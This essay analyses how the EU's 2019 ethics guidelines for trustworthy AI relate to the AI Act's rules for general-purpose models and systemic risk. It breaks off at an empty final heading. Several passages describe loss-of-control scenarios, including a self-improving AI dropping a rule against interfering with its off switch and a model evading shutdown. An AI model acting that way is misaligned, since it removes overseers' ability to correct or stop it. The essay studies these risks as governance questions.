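# Systemic risk in the EU's general-purpose AI rules and the 2019 requirements for trustworthy AI

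## What did the EU's expert group ask of AI systems in 2019?

The European Union has two ways of describing what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. In April 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, published seven requirements that an AI system should meet to count as trustworthy. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bases its rules for the most capable models, which can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question, on "systemic risk". This means large-scale risk specific to what the most advanced models can do. The examples in the Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the Act, include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

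People who work on the EU's general-purpose AI rules disagree about whether the EU needed a separate category for systemic risk. Some think the 2019 list of requirements could not have dealt with dangers on that scale, however it was read. Others think the list already held what mattered, and some critics accept the new category but think lawmakers drew it in the wrong place. Readers need to know what was on the list, who wrote it and what they meant it to do before they can judge these views.

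### The group and its task

In April 2018 the Commission published a strategy for AI that combined more investment, preparation for changes in the economy and an ethical and legal framework. Two months later it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, or HLEG. The lawyer Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission and gave an insider's account of its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). The Commission picked 52 experts from 28 countries, 44% of them women. They included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, people from consumer organisations and trade unions, and representatives of the companies that would have to follow what the group wrote.

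The Commission asked the HLEG for ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and for policy and investment recommendations for governments. Plenty of ethical principles for AI already existed. Several national governments, international bodies and private initiatives had started their own, and a company selling across the EU's single market could not easily tell which to follow. Most were also abstract. Almost everyone agrees that AI should respect human autonomy, for example, but a programmer can't tell from that principle what to do. The HLEG's job was to turn such principles into practical steps.

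The expert group had nine months to do its work. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, took more than 500 public comments over six weeks, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Its rules of procedure called for consensus, but any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, although according to the first page, not every member agreed with every statement. The guidelines are broad, as texts tend to be when 52 people with very different interests are all willing to sign them.

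The Guidelines are not binding. Critics saw a risk of "ethics-washing", where companies embrace voluntary principles to prevent binding laws. Smuha replied that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law. She was defending her own project as the group's coordinator, but the record mostly supports her. In their second document, published in June 2019, the same experts urged EU institutions to consider binding duties for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives, including mandatory traceability and oversight before use.

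### How the Guidelines fit together

The expert group's framework starts with three components. Trustworthy AI complies with existing law, respects ethical principles and values, and is robust both technically and in its social setting, because well-meant systems can also cause harm. The draft had combined the legal and ethical components, but the group separated them after commenters complained that it had confused the two. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient, so an AI system that complied fully with the law could still fail to be trustworthy.

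Under the components, the group set out four ethical principles drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights law more broadly: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means, roughly, that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. The group derived the seven requirements from these principles, then wrote an assessment list that turns each requirement into a set of questions a development team could work through.

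The group wrote for "AI practitioners", its term for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI other than as a consumer. It wanted them to assess more than the software. In the final text, the group wrote that trust depends on "the system in its overall context", including the people and organisations around the software. This was its reply to commenters who had objected that one can trust a person but not a machine.

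### The seven requirements in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a triage program for its emergency department. The program uses a patient's age, symptoms, pulse, temperature and medical record to propose an urgency level from one to five. A nurse reads the proposal and decides who sees a doctor first. The short official wording of each requirement below comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019); the applications to the hospital are illustrations.

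**Human agency and oversight.** AI should leave people able to make informed decisions, and someone should be able to supervise it, whether by approving each decision, monitoring the system as it runs, or deciding when to use it at all. For the triage tool, this means the nurse can see what a score is based on and has the authority and time to overrule it. A nurse with forty people waiting who clicks "accept" every time isn't really supervising the tool. The group also put fundamental rights under this heading, so before the hospital starts using the tool, it should ask whether the tool could interfere with anyone's right to care.

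**Technical robustness and safety.** Most of the engineering falls under this requirement, which covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The hospital would want to know how often the program rates a heart attack as a minor complaint, whether the same patient entered twice gets the same score, and whether an intruder on the network could alter the readings. It also needs a plan for when the program stops working, which could be as simple as a paper protocol that every nurse has practised.

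**Privacy and data governance.** This requirement covers the protection of personal data, the quality and integrity of data, and who may access it. Because medical records are highly sensitive, the hospital has to decide which staff can open them through the tool and whether the vendor may keep copies. Data quality matters just as much. If one ward's thermometers report in Fahrenheit and the program expects Celsius, every score from that ward will be unreliable.

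For the group, **transparency** meant traceability, explainability and communication. If the hospital logs the inputs, score and software version for each patient, it can later reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong. Explanations should suit the listener. The nurse needs to know that low blood pressure drove the score, while an engineer investigating a fault needs far more detail. People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. The hospital might tell patients this with a sign at the desk and by answering their questions plainly.

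**Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Suppose the vendor trained the program mainly on men's records, so it underrates heart attacks in women, whose symptoms can differ. Its average accuracy could still look excellent, so the hospital has to compare error rates between groups of patients to find the problem. The requirement also covers accessibility, such as whether a blind patient can use the check-in screen, and consultation with the people the system affects, which here includes at least nurses and patients' groups.

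**Societal and environmental well-being.** The group said AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and developers should consider the environment, other living beings, and the effects on society and democracy. A hospital can calculate the tool's electricity use and monitor whether its nurses are losing the ability to triage without it. Wider effects are harder for it to assess. If every hospital in the country bought the same program, one flaw would affect all of them at once, and no single hospital would discover the shared risk by examining its own copy.

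**Accountability.** An outside auditor should be able to examine the algorithm, the data and the design process. Staff should be able to report a bad score, and a patient who waited too long because of a bad score should have an accessible way to seek redress. The group placed trade-offs under this heading after commenters asked what to do when requirements conflict. If the hospital sets the tool to miss fewer emergencies, the tool will also send more healthy people to the front of the queue. The hospital should make that choice openly and write down its reasons. The group said a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

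Some of these requirements describe properties of the tool, such as its accuracy or its resistance to attack. Others describe what the hospital does, such as supervising, consulting, keeping logs and hearing complaints. Both kinds are assessed for one system in one setting. The same program could pass in a large city hospital and fail in a children's clinic, because the patients and staff differ. Commenters had pressed the group to put more weight on context, and it tried to do so in the revised text.

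### What counts as a failure

Near the end of the Guidelines, the group gave examples of good uses of AI and of "critical concerns". Its premise was that a critical concern arises when someone violates one of the components of trustworthy AI. The concerns included AI systems that conceal what they are, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, and the group added a short paragraph on longer-term dangers.

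On that premise, a harm means that some requirement was not met. If a patient dies in the waiting room, the investigator looks for the missing safeguard, perhaps a test on women's records or a nurse with time to think. This approach is sensible when people already know what a good system looks like, as they more or less do for triage, but it helps less with a danger that nobody has yet connected to a missing safeguard.

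The group called its list of requirements non-exhaustive and presented the Guidelines as a document it expected to revise. So if a danger is missing from the seven headings, that is only weak evidence that the experts thought it wasn't real. It is better evidence that a developer using the list in 2019 would not have checked for it.

### The self-assessment checklist

The assessment list was the least finished part of the Guidelines. The group had hoped to try it out on a few real uses before publication but ran out of time, so organisations tested it afterwards, from 26 June to 1 December 2019. They gave feedback through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020.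 The group's mandate, which the Commission had extended by a year, ended that month.

ALTAI has one section for each requirement. Testers had found the earlier list hard to use. The web version, the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the group cut the number of questions, reduced overlap, and clearly separated existing legal requirements from its own recommendations. Organisations may pick the questions that suit their system and add their own. Users answer some questions to describe the system and others to generate recommendations, then rate their organisation's compliance.

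According to the AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results are confidential to the user. That probably leads users to answer more frankly, since a hospital can privately admit that its fallback plan is poor. But patients and regulators learn nothing from the results unless the hospital shares them.

### Models, systems and the law that followed

The HLEG wrote about AI systems, but much of the later argument concerns AI models, which EU law distinguishes from systems. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by repeatedly running the model on data until it turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the product around the model, with an interface and a use. The preamble to the EU AI Act describes models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own, because they still need further parts such as a user interface. The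 Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The European Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it will usually have an interface of some kind.

The definition attached to the EU AI Act's *Article 51* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. The Act's definitions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also distinguish providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

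Suppose the hospital's triage company had built its system on a general-purpose model from another firm. That firm would provide the model, the triage company would provide the system, and the hospital would deploy it. The same model might also be used in a homework app and a bank's help desk. The model's provider couldn't say whether the nurse has time to overrule a score, because that depends on how the hospital arranges its work. It could answer some of the other questions from 2019, such as those about security or the quality of its training data. How far the seven requirements for systems also apply to models therefore varies by requirement.

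A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Developers measure the computation used to train a model by counting these steps. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that trigger the systemic-risk rules. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would take about 116 days to complete 10^25 of them.

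The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached an informal deal in December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). Governments elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha pointed out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

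Most of those rules concern AI systems and depend on each system's intended purpose. A triage tool or a program that sorts job applications can be "high-risk" because of the decision it feeds into, whatever technology it uses. The rules for general-purpose models form a separate chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but EU lawmakers changed the timetable through an amending regulation. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment's preamble, covers changes including later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office.

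The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, eight days before its guidelines on which providers the duties cover. Signing the Code is voluntary, as following the 2019 Guidelines was, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show the AI Office another way of doing so.

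## Did the 2019 guidelines foresee society-wide danger and loss of control?

The expert group discussed loss of control more openly in its draft than in its final Guidelines. In the December 2018 draft, it warned that a future AI might drift away from human values as it improved itself. In the final version of April 2019, it kept only a general paragraph and a sceptical footnote. But between the two versions, the group also asked more of developers on safety, misuse and the effects of AI on democracy. Those additions are closer to the later EU rules than the passage it cut.

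### The December draft

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that already existed or were being developed: identifying people without their consent, systems that people mistake for humans, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth covered "potential longer-term concerns". The group's members said they had not agreed how serious any of these concerns were. They separately warned that the long-term passage was "highly controversial" and asked the public to comment on it.

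Some of the near-term concerns were society-wide. The experts feared that autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race, and that whoever controls covert AI could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. In these cases the danger comes from people who misuse AI, compete over it or hand decisions to it. The long-term passage is the only place where the group considered an AI that escapes human control by changing itself.

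The passage began with the AI of its day, which was domain-specific. A program that read X-rays couldn't also translate a letter, and trained engineers had to specify its goals precisely. The experts called the long-term scenarios speculative and thought they might be very unlikely, but that some could cause very great harm. One example was artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, which might suffer and have a claim to rights. Another was artificial moral agents, systems that make their own moral judgments and act on them, which would make it hard to keep responsibility with humans.

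Their remaining example, self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), comes closest to what the EU now calls loss of control. An AGI would have abilities across many domains. The group imagined one that develops a more powerful successor without supervision, and that successor then develops another. In a footnote, it warned that such an AI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had implemented those values carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same. Suppose engineers build the first version so that it never interferes with its own off switch. They can test that version, but each version then designs the next, and one of them may leave the rule out.

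This is narrower than the Code of Practice's use of "loss of control", which covers any case where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, a model could evade shutdown without having built a successor. The group also said that its warning did not yet apply to existing systems, or to systems that learn gradually from experience. Still, the footnote gives a reason why good intentions at the design stage might not be enough.

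In the 2018 draft, the experts wanted people to invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks, including "black swans", events so rare that nobody may ever have observed one. They noted that scientists cannot calculate the probability of such an event. Ordinary risk assessment weighs a harm by its likelihood, so it is hard to apply here, which is probably why the group asked for research instead of giving developers specific safeguards.

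### What was left in April

In the final Guidelines, the group moved the critical concerns from the first chapter, where they came before the requirements, to the end. It kept its observation that AI was domain-specific and its reference to "black swans". It concluded that the high stakes and the uncertainty called for regular assessment of long-term concerns, but didn't name anyone to carry it out.

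The explanation of how a self-improving AI might lose its values was gone. A new footnote listed AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI as things that some people regard as long-term concerns and many others consider unrealistic. These ideas are very different. Someone can doubt that a machine will ever be conscious and still worry that a capable machine will be hard to control, since control problems don't depend on consciousness. Readers can't tell which of the five ideas the sceptics doubted, or how strongly.

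In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta reported that two members of the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. They interviewed members of the group but quote neither Dignum nor Floridi on this point, so the claim is best treated as one side's account. They also wrote that the section had disappeared completely, which overstates the cut. If they are right about the threat, the pressure to remove the passage came at least partly from academics who work on ethics, not only from the companies in the group.

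The group had reasonable grounds for the cut. It was writing practical guidance, and a hospital buying a triage program doesn't need a paragraph on machine consciousness. Its 52 members disagreed and were trying to produce a text they could all sign. No AI of the time was general, and nobody could clearly show how an X-ray classifier would lead to an AGI that redesigns itself. Warning about remote scenarios might also have put off readers who needed the group's advice on biased data.

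But the members who wanted the passage had accepted most of this, including that current AI was domain-specific and that the scenarios were speculative. They argued that a small chance of very great harm deserves some attention in advance. That argument doesn't require a long-term section in a developer's checklist, but it does support keeping the explanation somewhere in the document. The group expected to revise the Guidelines as the technology changed, and the footnote on alignment would have given whoever carried out the "regular assessment" some idea of what to look for.

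### Metzinger, Häggström and the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the group's most outspoken internal critic. In slides for a European Parliament panel three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the "many unsolved issues" and called the Guidelines short-sighted. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers. After publication he went further in a newspaper commentary, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called them the best in the world on the subject.

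Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, shared Metzinger's disappointment. They had worked together on some text for the Guidelines towards the end of the process, but Häggström wrote on his blog that none of it had made it into the final version. He recommended Metzinger's commentary and quoted its complaint that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". A paragraph on long-term risks survived, so the Guidelines did not ignore them entirely, but the criticism is fair in that developers were not required to do anything about those risks.

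Metzinger's other main complaint was about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, were to propose them. According to Klöver and Fanta, they held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to delete the term. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

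Much of this seems to have happened out of public view. The consultation draft of December 2018 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", so the people who commented on it could not defend those terms. The topics on Metzinger's list remained as "concerns", which is weaker, since a developer can weigh a concern against other things. However, the final text isn't as flexible as he suggested. The group treated some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and its rule on trade-offs could require a developer to abandon a design. The weakness is that each developer decides for itself whether it must do so.

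None of the red lines that Klöver and Fanta describe was about self-improving AI. Restoring them would have produced firmer rules on surveillance and weapons, but not on AI that its developer can't control.

### What the group added on safety

The safety requirement was expanded while the long-term passage was cut back. The December draft listed robustness and safety separately among its ten requirements. Safety meant that a system should do what it was supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment, and that developers should have processes for assessing risks. The safety item did not indicate how much protection a particular system needed, although elsewhere in the list the group asked for stricter testing of more autonomous systems.

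In the final text, the group combined robustness and safety and added the principle that the safety measures a system needs depend on the size of the risk it poses, which in turn depends on its capabilities. A program that can only sort patients by urgency needs fewer precautions than one that can also write software and send messages. If developers can foresee particularly high risks from the development process or the finished system, they should develop and test safety measures proactively.

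This is close to the idea behind the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, which place extra duties on providers of the most capable models. The main difference is that the HLEG left each developer to judge how capable its system was and how much testing was enough. Under the Act, lawmakers set a presumption of high capability based on training compute, and a regulator can check what the provider has done.

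The group also strengthened its treatment of misuse. A technology is "dual-use" if people can use it for harmful as well as beneficial ends. A program that searches for safe medicines, for example, might also help someone search for poisons. The draft mentioned AI's dual-use nature in passing and included a checklist question about accidental or malicious misuse. The final Guidelines included misuse in the security requirement, under which developers should consider unintended applications and possible abuse by malicious actors, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

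### The advice from Cambridge

The treatment of misuse resembles advice the group received from Avin and Belfield, two researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Their response to the consultation concentrated on practical methods, drawn mostly from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that they had co-written with experts from universities and industry. They didn't discuss the passage on long-term concerns, despite their centre's focus.

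They urged the group to keep robustness and safety as stand-alone requirements, comparing an AI system to a bridge, which must be reliable and safe for its users to be considered trustworthy. They recommended red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also wanted developers to forecast which advances would make cyberattacks more effective, assess the risks of some research before publishing it, and report vulnerabilities confidentially so that others could fix them. Companies could limit harmful uses of a powerful system by offering access to it as a central service without handing over its technical details.

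In a more ambitious proposal, Avin and Belfield suggested that it might sometimes be feasible to monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware, talent, code and data, as governments already monitor fissile material and chemical plants. The HLEG did not adopt this in its requirements. The AI Act's presumption based on training compute is similar but more limited, because it also uses an input to decide which developers need closer attention.

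The letter's influence is hard to judge. In the final Guidelines, the group cited the malicious-use report in a footnote to its passage on abuse, which suggests the report at least helped. But the group also received hundreds of other comments, and it had a more direct link to the Cambridge centre. Jaan Tallinn, one of the 52 experts, was a co-founder of CSER, as the centre pointed out when the Guidelines came out.

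### Democracy and the June recommendations

None of the ten requirements in the December draft was about society as a whole, although the experts wrote elsewhere in the draft that AI must not interfere with democratic processes and that developers should protect societies from ideological polarisation. Christiane Woopen, who chaired a separate ethics group advising the Commission, had broader criticisms of the early work. In a letter that the Commission published on 5 February 2019, she expressed "serious concerns" about its "societal vision", according to Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019). She thought the Commission risked treating technological mastery as an end in itself.

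By April the group had added societal and environmental well-being to its list of requirements. It asked developers to assess a system's effects on institutions, democracy and society at large as well as on individuals, with particular care around elections. This was a substantial improvement on the draft, because a political chatbot could treat each user fairly and still distort an election by nudging millions of people slightly in the same direction. Only an assessment at the level of society would detect that. It is less clear whether such an assessment could have dealt with the dangers now covered by systemic risk.

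The group returned to some of these issues in its Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019. It proposed that regulation become stricter as the likelihood or impact of a risk increases, counted harm to society as well as to individuals, and favoured a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. It also called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals, so at least one of Metzinger's red lines reappeared within three months.

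The recommendations made much less progress on loss of control. The group asked EU institutions to consider binding duties for systems that can significantly affect people's lives. This criterion works well for a program that screens job applicants, because a regulator can see whom it affects and how, but it is a poor fit for an AI that becomes dangerous during development, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

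## How did the seven requirements become duties for high-risk uses?

In 2019 the seven requirements were voluntary. By 2024 EU lawmakers had turned most of them into legal duties, but only for AI systems with certain uses, and the duties fell mainly on the companies that develop those systems. Societal and environmental well-being, the requirement most closely related to society-wide risk, remained voluntary.

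### From the Guidelines to the White Paper

The HLEG expected legislation, and wrote in the Guidelines that they were no substitute for regulation. In June 2019 it issued 33 recommendations, which were also non-binding. According to Smuha, it used them to ask EU institutions to consider binding duties for some systems and to explore binding rules on its "critical concerns".

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised in 2019 to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. She took office on 1 December. Eleven weeks later, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for consultation, but had not yet proposed a bill.

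In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission drew on feedback from a trial of the assessment list written by its High-Level Expert Group (HLEG). The feedback showed that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission planned binding rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. *AI outlook Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (2020), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, noted that these rules echoed the HLEG's list of requirements. But the Commission planned no duty on societal and environmental well-being, so that requirement was dropped from the binding rules more than a year before the first draft of the law.

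The planned rules covered only "high-risk" applications. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)* explains that an application had to meet two conditions to qualify as high-risk. It had to belong to a risky sector, such as healthcare, and the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment calendar would meet the first condition but not the second. The Commission made exceptions for recruitment and facial recognition, which would count as high-risk in any sector. Providers of other applications could choose to follow the rules and earn a voluntary label.

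On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on AI ethics, with a complete draft attached. The resolution was not binding, because Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but the draft kept more of the 2019 list than the White Paper had. For high-risk AI, it contained articles on safety, transparency, bias, privacy and redress, as well as social responsibility and environmental sustainability. The last two were broadly worded and might have been hard to enforce. Still, they gave the Commission an example of how to put well-being into law six months before it published its own proposal, and it chose not to follow it.

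### Product safety and intended purpose

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and modelled it on the EU's product-safety law, which covers lifts, toys and medical devices. Under this law, legislators write general requirements and standards organisations work out the technical detail. A manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with an outside assessor, then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product anywhere in the EU. National authorities can inspect products already on the market and order recalls.

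The proposal had four tiers of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices whose risks it considered unacceptable. Providers could sell high-risk systems if the systems met mandatory requirements. Companies using chatbots or deepfakes would mostly have to disclose that AI was involved. Other systems, such as spam filters and video games, would face no new obligations, though their providers could follow voluntary codes of conduct. Smuha and Morandini called the move from ethics guidelines to a legal framework an important milestone, although the proposal would not be binding until Parliament and the Council adopted it.

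The Commission revived some of the HLEG's abandoned red lines in this scheme. It proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It chose a duty of disclosure, rather than a ban, for AI that people might mistake for a human. The proposed law excluded autonomous weapons, along with all other systems built only for military use.

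A system's tier depends largely on its intended purpose. According to the definition attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, this is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and, in the final version, the triage of emergency patients.

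So the hospital's triage program is high-risk because its vendor sells it for triage. If the vendor adapted the same software to schedule cleaners around busy periods, patients' safety would no longer depend on it in the same way, and the emergency-triage entry wouldn't apply. Regulating by intended use is sensible for a product with one use, but it suits a model with thousands of possible uses much less well. Lawmakers discovered this when general-purpose models arrived in the middle of the negotiations.

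### Which requirements became duties?

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the core requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must make sure their systems meet them before sale. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to supervise the system. The requirements match the 2019 list fairly closely, with one obvious gap.

| 2019 requirement | Main duties in Articles 9 to 15 | What these articles leave out |
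|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | A general assessment of whether to use the system at all |
| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks (Article 9); ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Use suitable, good-quality data (Article 10) | Most of privacy, which data protection law covers |
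| Transparency | Keep technical documents (Article 11) and logs (Article 12); give deployers instructions (Article 13) | Explanations for the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for and correct bias in the data (Article 10) | Consultation with the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Effects on society, democracy and the environment |
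| Accountability | Keep records that authorities can check (Articles 11 and 12) | Redress |

Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. Certain deployers, including public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system (Article 27), and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them (Article 86). But the main audience has shifted from the people affected to the deployer. The HLEG wanted the vendor to consult nurses and patients' groups, while Article 13 requires it to give the hospital proper instructions, which it can do without consulting patients.

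*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reads too much into Articles 27 and 40 when it links them to the well-being requirement and treats them as requiring systems to meet wider ethical and sustainability goals. Article 27 is about the rights of the people a deployment affects, and Article 40 is about technical standards. The SDI Alliance explains that the Commission must ask standards bodies for work on reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume. That request doesn't oblige the triage vendor to use less electricity, and the alliance calls the companies' own environmental duties "meager".

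Lawmakers' own account of the high-risk rules supports the narrower reading. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the risks these requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. An engineer can look for all of these in a single product, but damage to democracy is harder to find that way, which is probably why the requirement on well-being fitted so badly into a law based on product safety.

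A duty to assess effects on society can be legally binding. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate, which they can do because each sees what millions of users are doing. The AI Act's final Annex III also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but that entry does not cover a general chatbot that shifts votes without anyone intending it to.

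### What happened to the list itself

Parliament made another attempt to give the 2019 list legal force in its negotiating position of June 2023. It wanted everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles when developing or using AI systems and foundation models, a term then used for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The six principles were the HLEG's requirements without accountability, so they included social and environmental well-being. The duty was weak because Parliament also specified that applying the principles to AI systems in general would not create new obligations under the Act. Even so, it would have put the older list into the Act's operative text and extended it to models, but the negotiators dropped the provision.

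What remains of the list is mostly in the preamble. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* calls it "seven non-binding ethical principles". The HLEG had called them "requirements" because they were meant to be the practical part. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. Still, lawmakers express the hope in Recital 27 that developers will apply the principles to AI models "when possible", so they considered the list relevant to models as well as finished systems.

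The seven requirements had more influence on the high-risk rules. Under the European Commission's *Recital 7*, those rules should take the Guidelines into account, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the Guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. That description is fair for high-risk systems such as a hiring program or a triage tool, but for systems outside that tier the Guidelines are closer to voluntary advice.

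Article 95 covers what lawmakers left voluntary. The AI Office and national governments must encourage codes of conduct, and a company, an industry association or a group that includes civil society can write one. A code can apply the high-risk requirements to other systems. It can also commit companies to parts of the Guidelines, lower environmental impact, inclusive design or protection for vulnerable people, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* extends the encouragement to providers and deployers of all AI systems, "high-risk or not". A company can therefore adopt the whole 2019 list, but the Act gives regulators no power to make it do so.

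### Is a system trustworthy if its risks are acceptable?

The Commission kept the HLEG's word "trustworthy" in its 2021 proposal. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the Commission gave the word a narrower meaning. The proposal would ban practices with "unacceptable" risks and allow a high-risk system onto the market if, among other things, its remaining risks were "acceptable". According to the paper, this confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness, because an expert can reasonably accept a risk on a technical assessment without the system, or the institution using it, deserving the public's trust.

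Laux and colleagues were particularly concerned about who decides which risks are acceptable. Deciding how many heart attacks a triage tool may miss involves values as well as engineering, and under the proposal the developer would usually decide, despite having a commercial interest in the answer. Smuha, who had coordinated the HLEG, had made the same criticism with other colleagues. Outside assessors might not solve the problem, because the companies they assess pay them and they may want repeat business. Laux and colleagues also think trustworthiness has to be built over time through checks, communication and accountability, so a label applied before sale can't establish it.

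A review of 71 papers examined what makes people trust AI in public services. In one experiment, US residents trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used them. Other studies found that people trusted AI more when a human took part in the decision. This effect is easy to abuse. For example, a hospital could reassure patients by having a nurse sit beside the program, even if she never overruled it. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, so they are weak evidence about how Europeans would react to the Act, but the argument about who sets the threshold doesn't depend on them.

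Part of the criticism also applies to the HLEG. As Laux and colleagues acknowledge, the group had told developers to prevent "unacceptable harm" and to stop if they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But the HLEG combined this threshold with consultation and redress, and the Commission's proposal had much less of either. The proposal did go further than a single check before sale, since providers would also have to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

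Thresholds also make the law easier to enforce. A regulator can fine a company for selling a system with a serious fault that it failed to address, but would struggle to fine one for not deserving trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents the risk tiers and the CE mark as stand-ins for trustworthiness. Patients cannot audit a hospital's triage program, so they rely on a certification process that public authorities oversee. Laux and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, writing that without binding law, developers could choose whichever ethical framework suited their business.

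This justifies having a threshold, but not letting the developer set it. Lawmakers kept the "acceptable" test in the final Act without specifying who must judge what is acceptable. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so the CE mark on a hiring program rests on the provider's own assessment. *Beyond trustworthy AI* adds that the Act has no explicit policy goal for human trust, whether in other people or in institutions. The Act is probably best read as a safety law that uses ambitious language.

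### The move to 2027 and 2028

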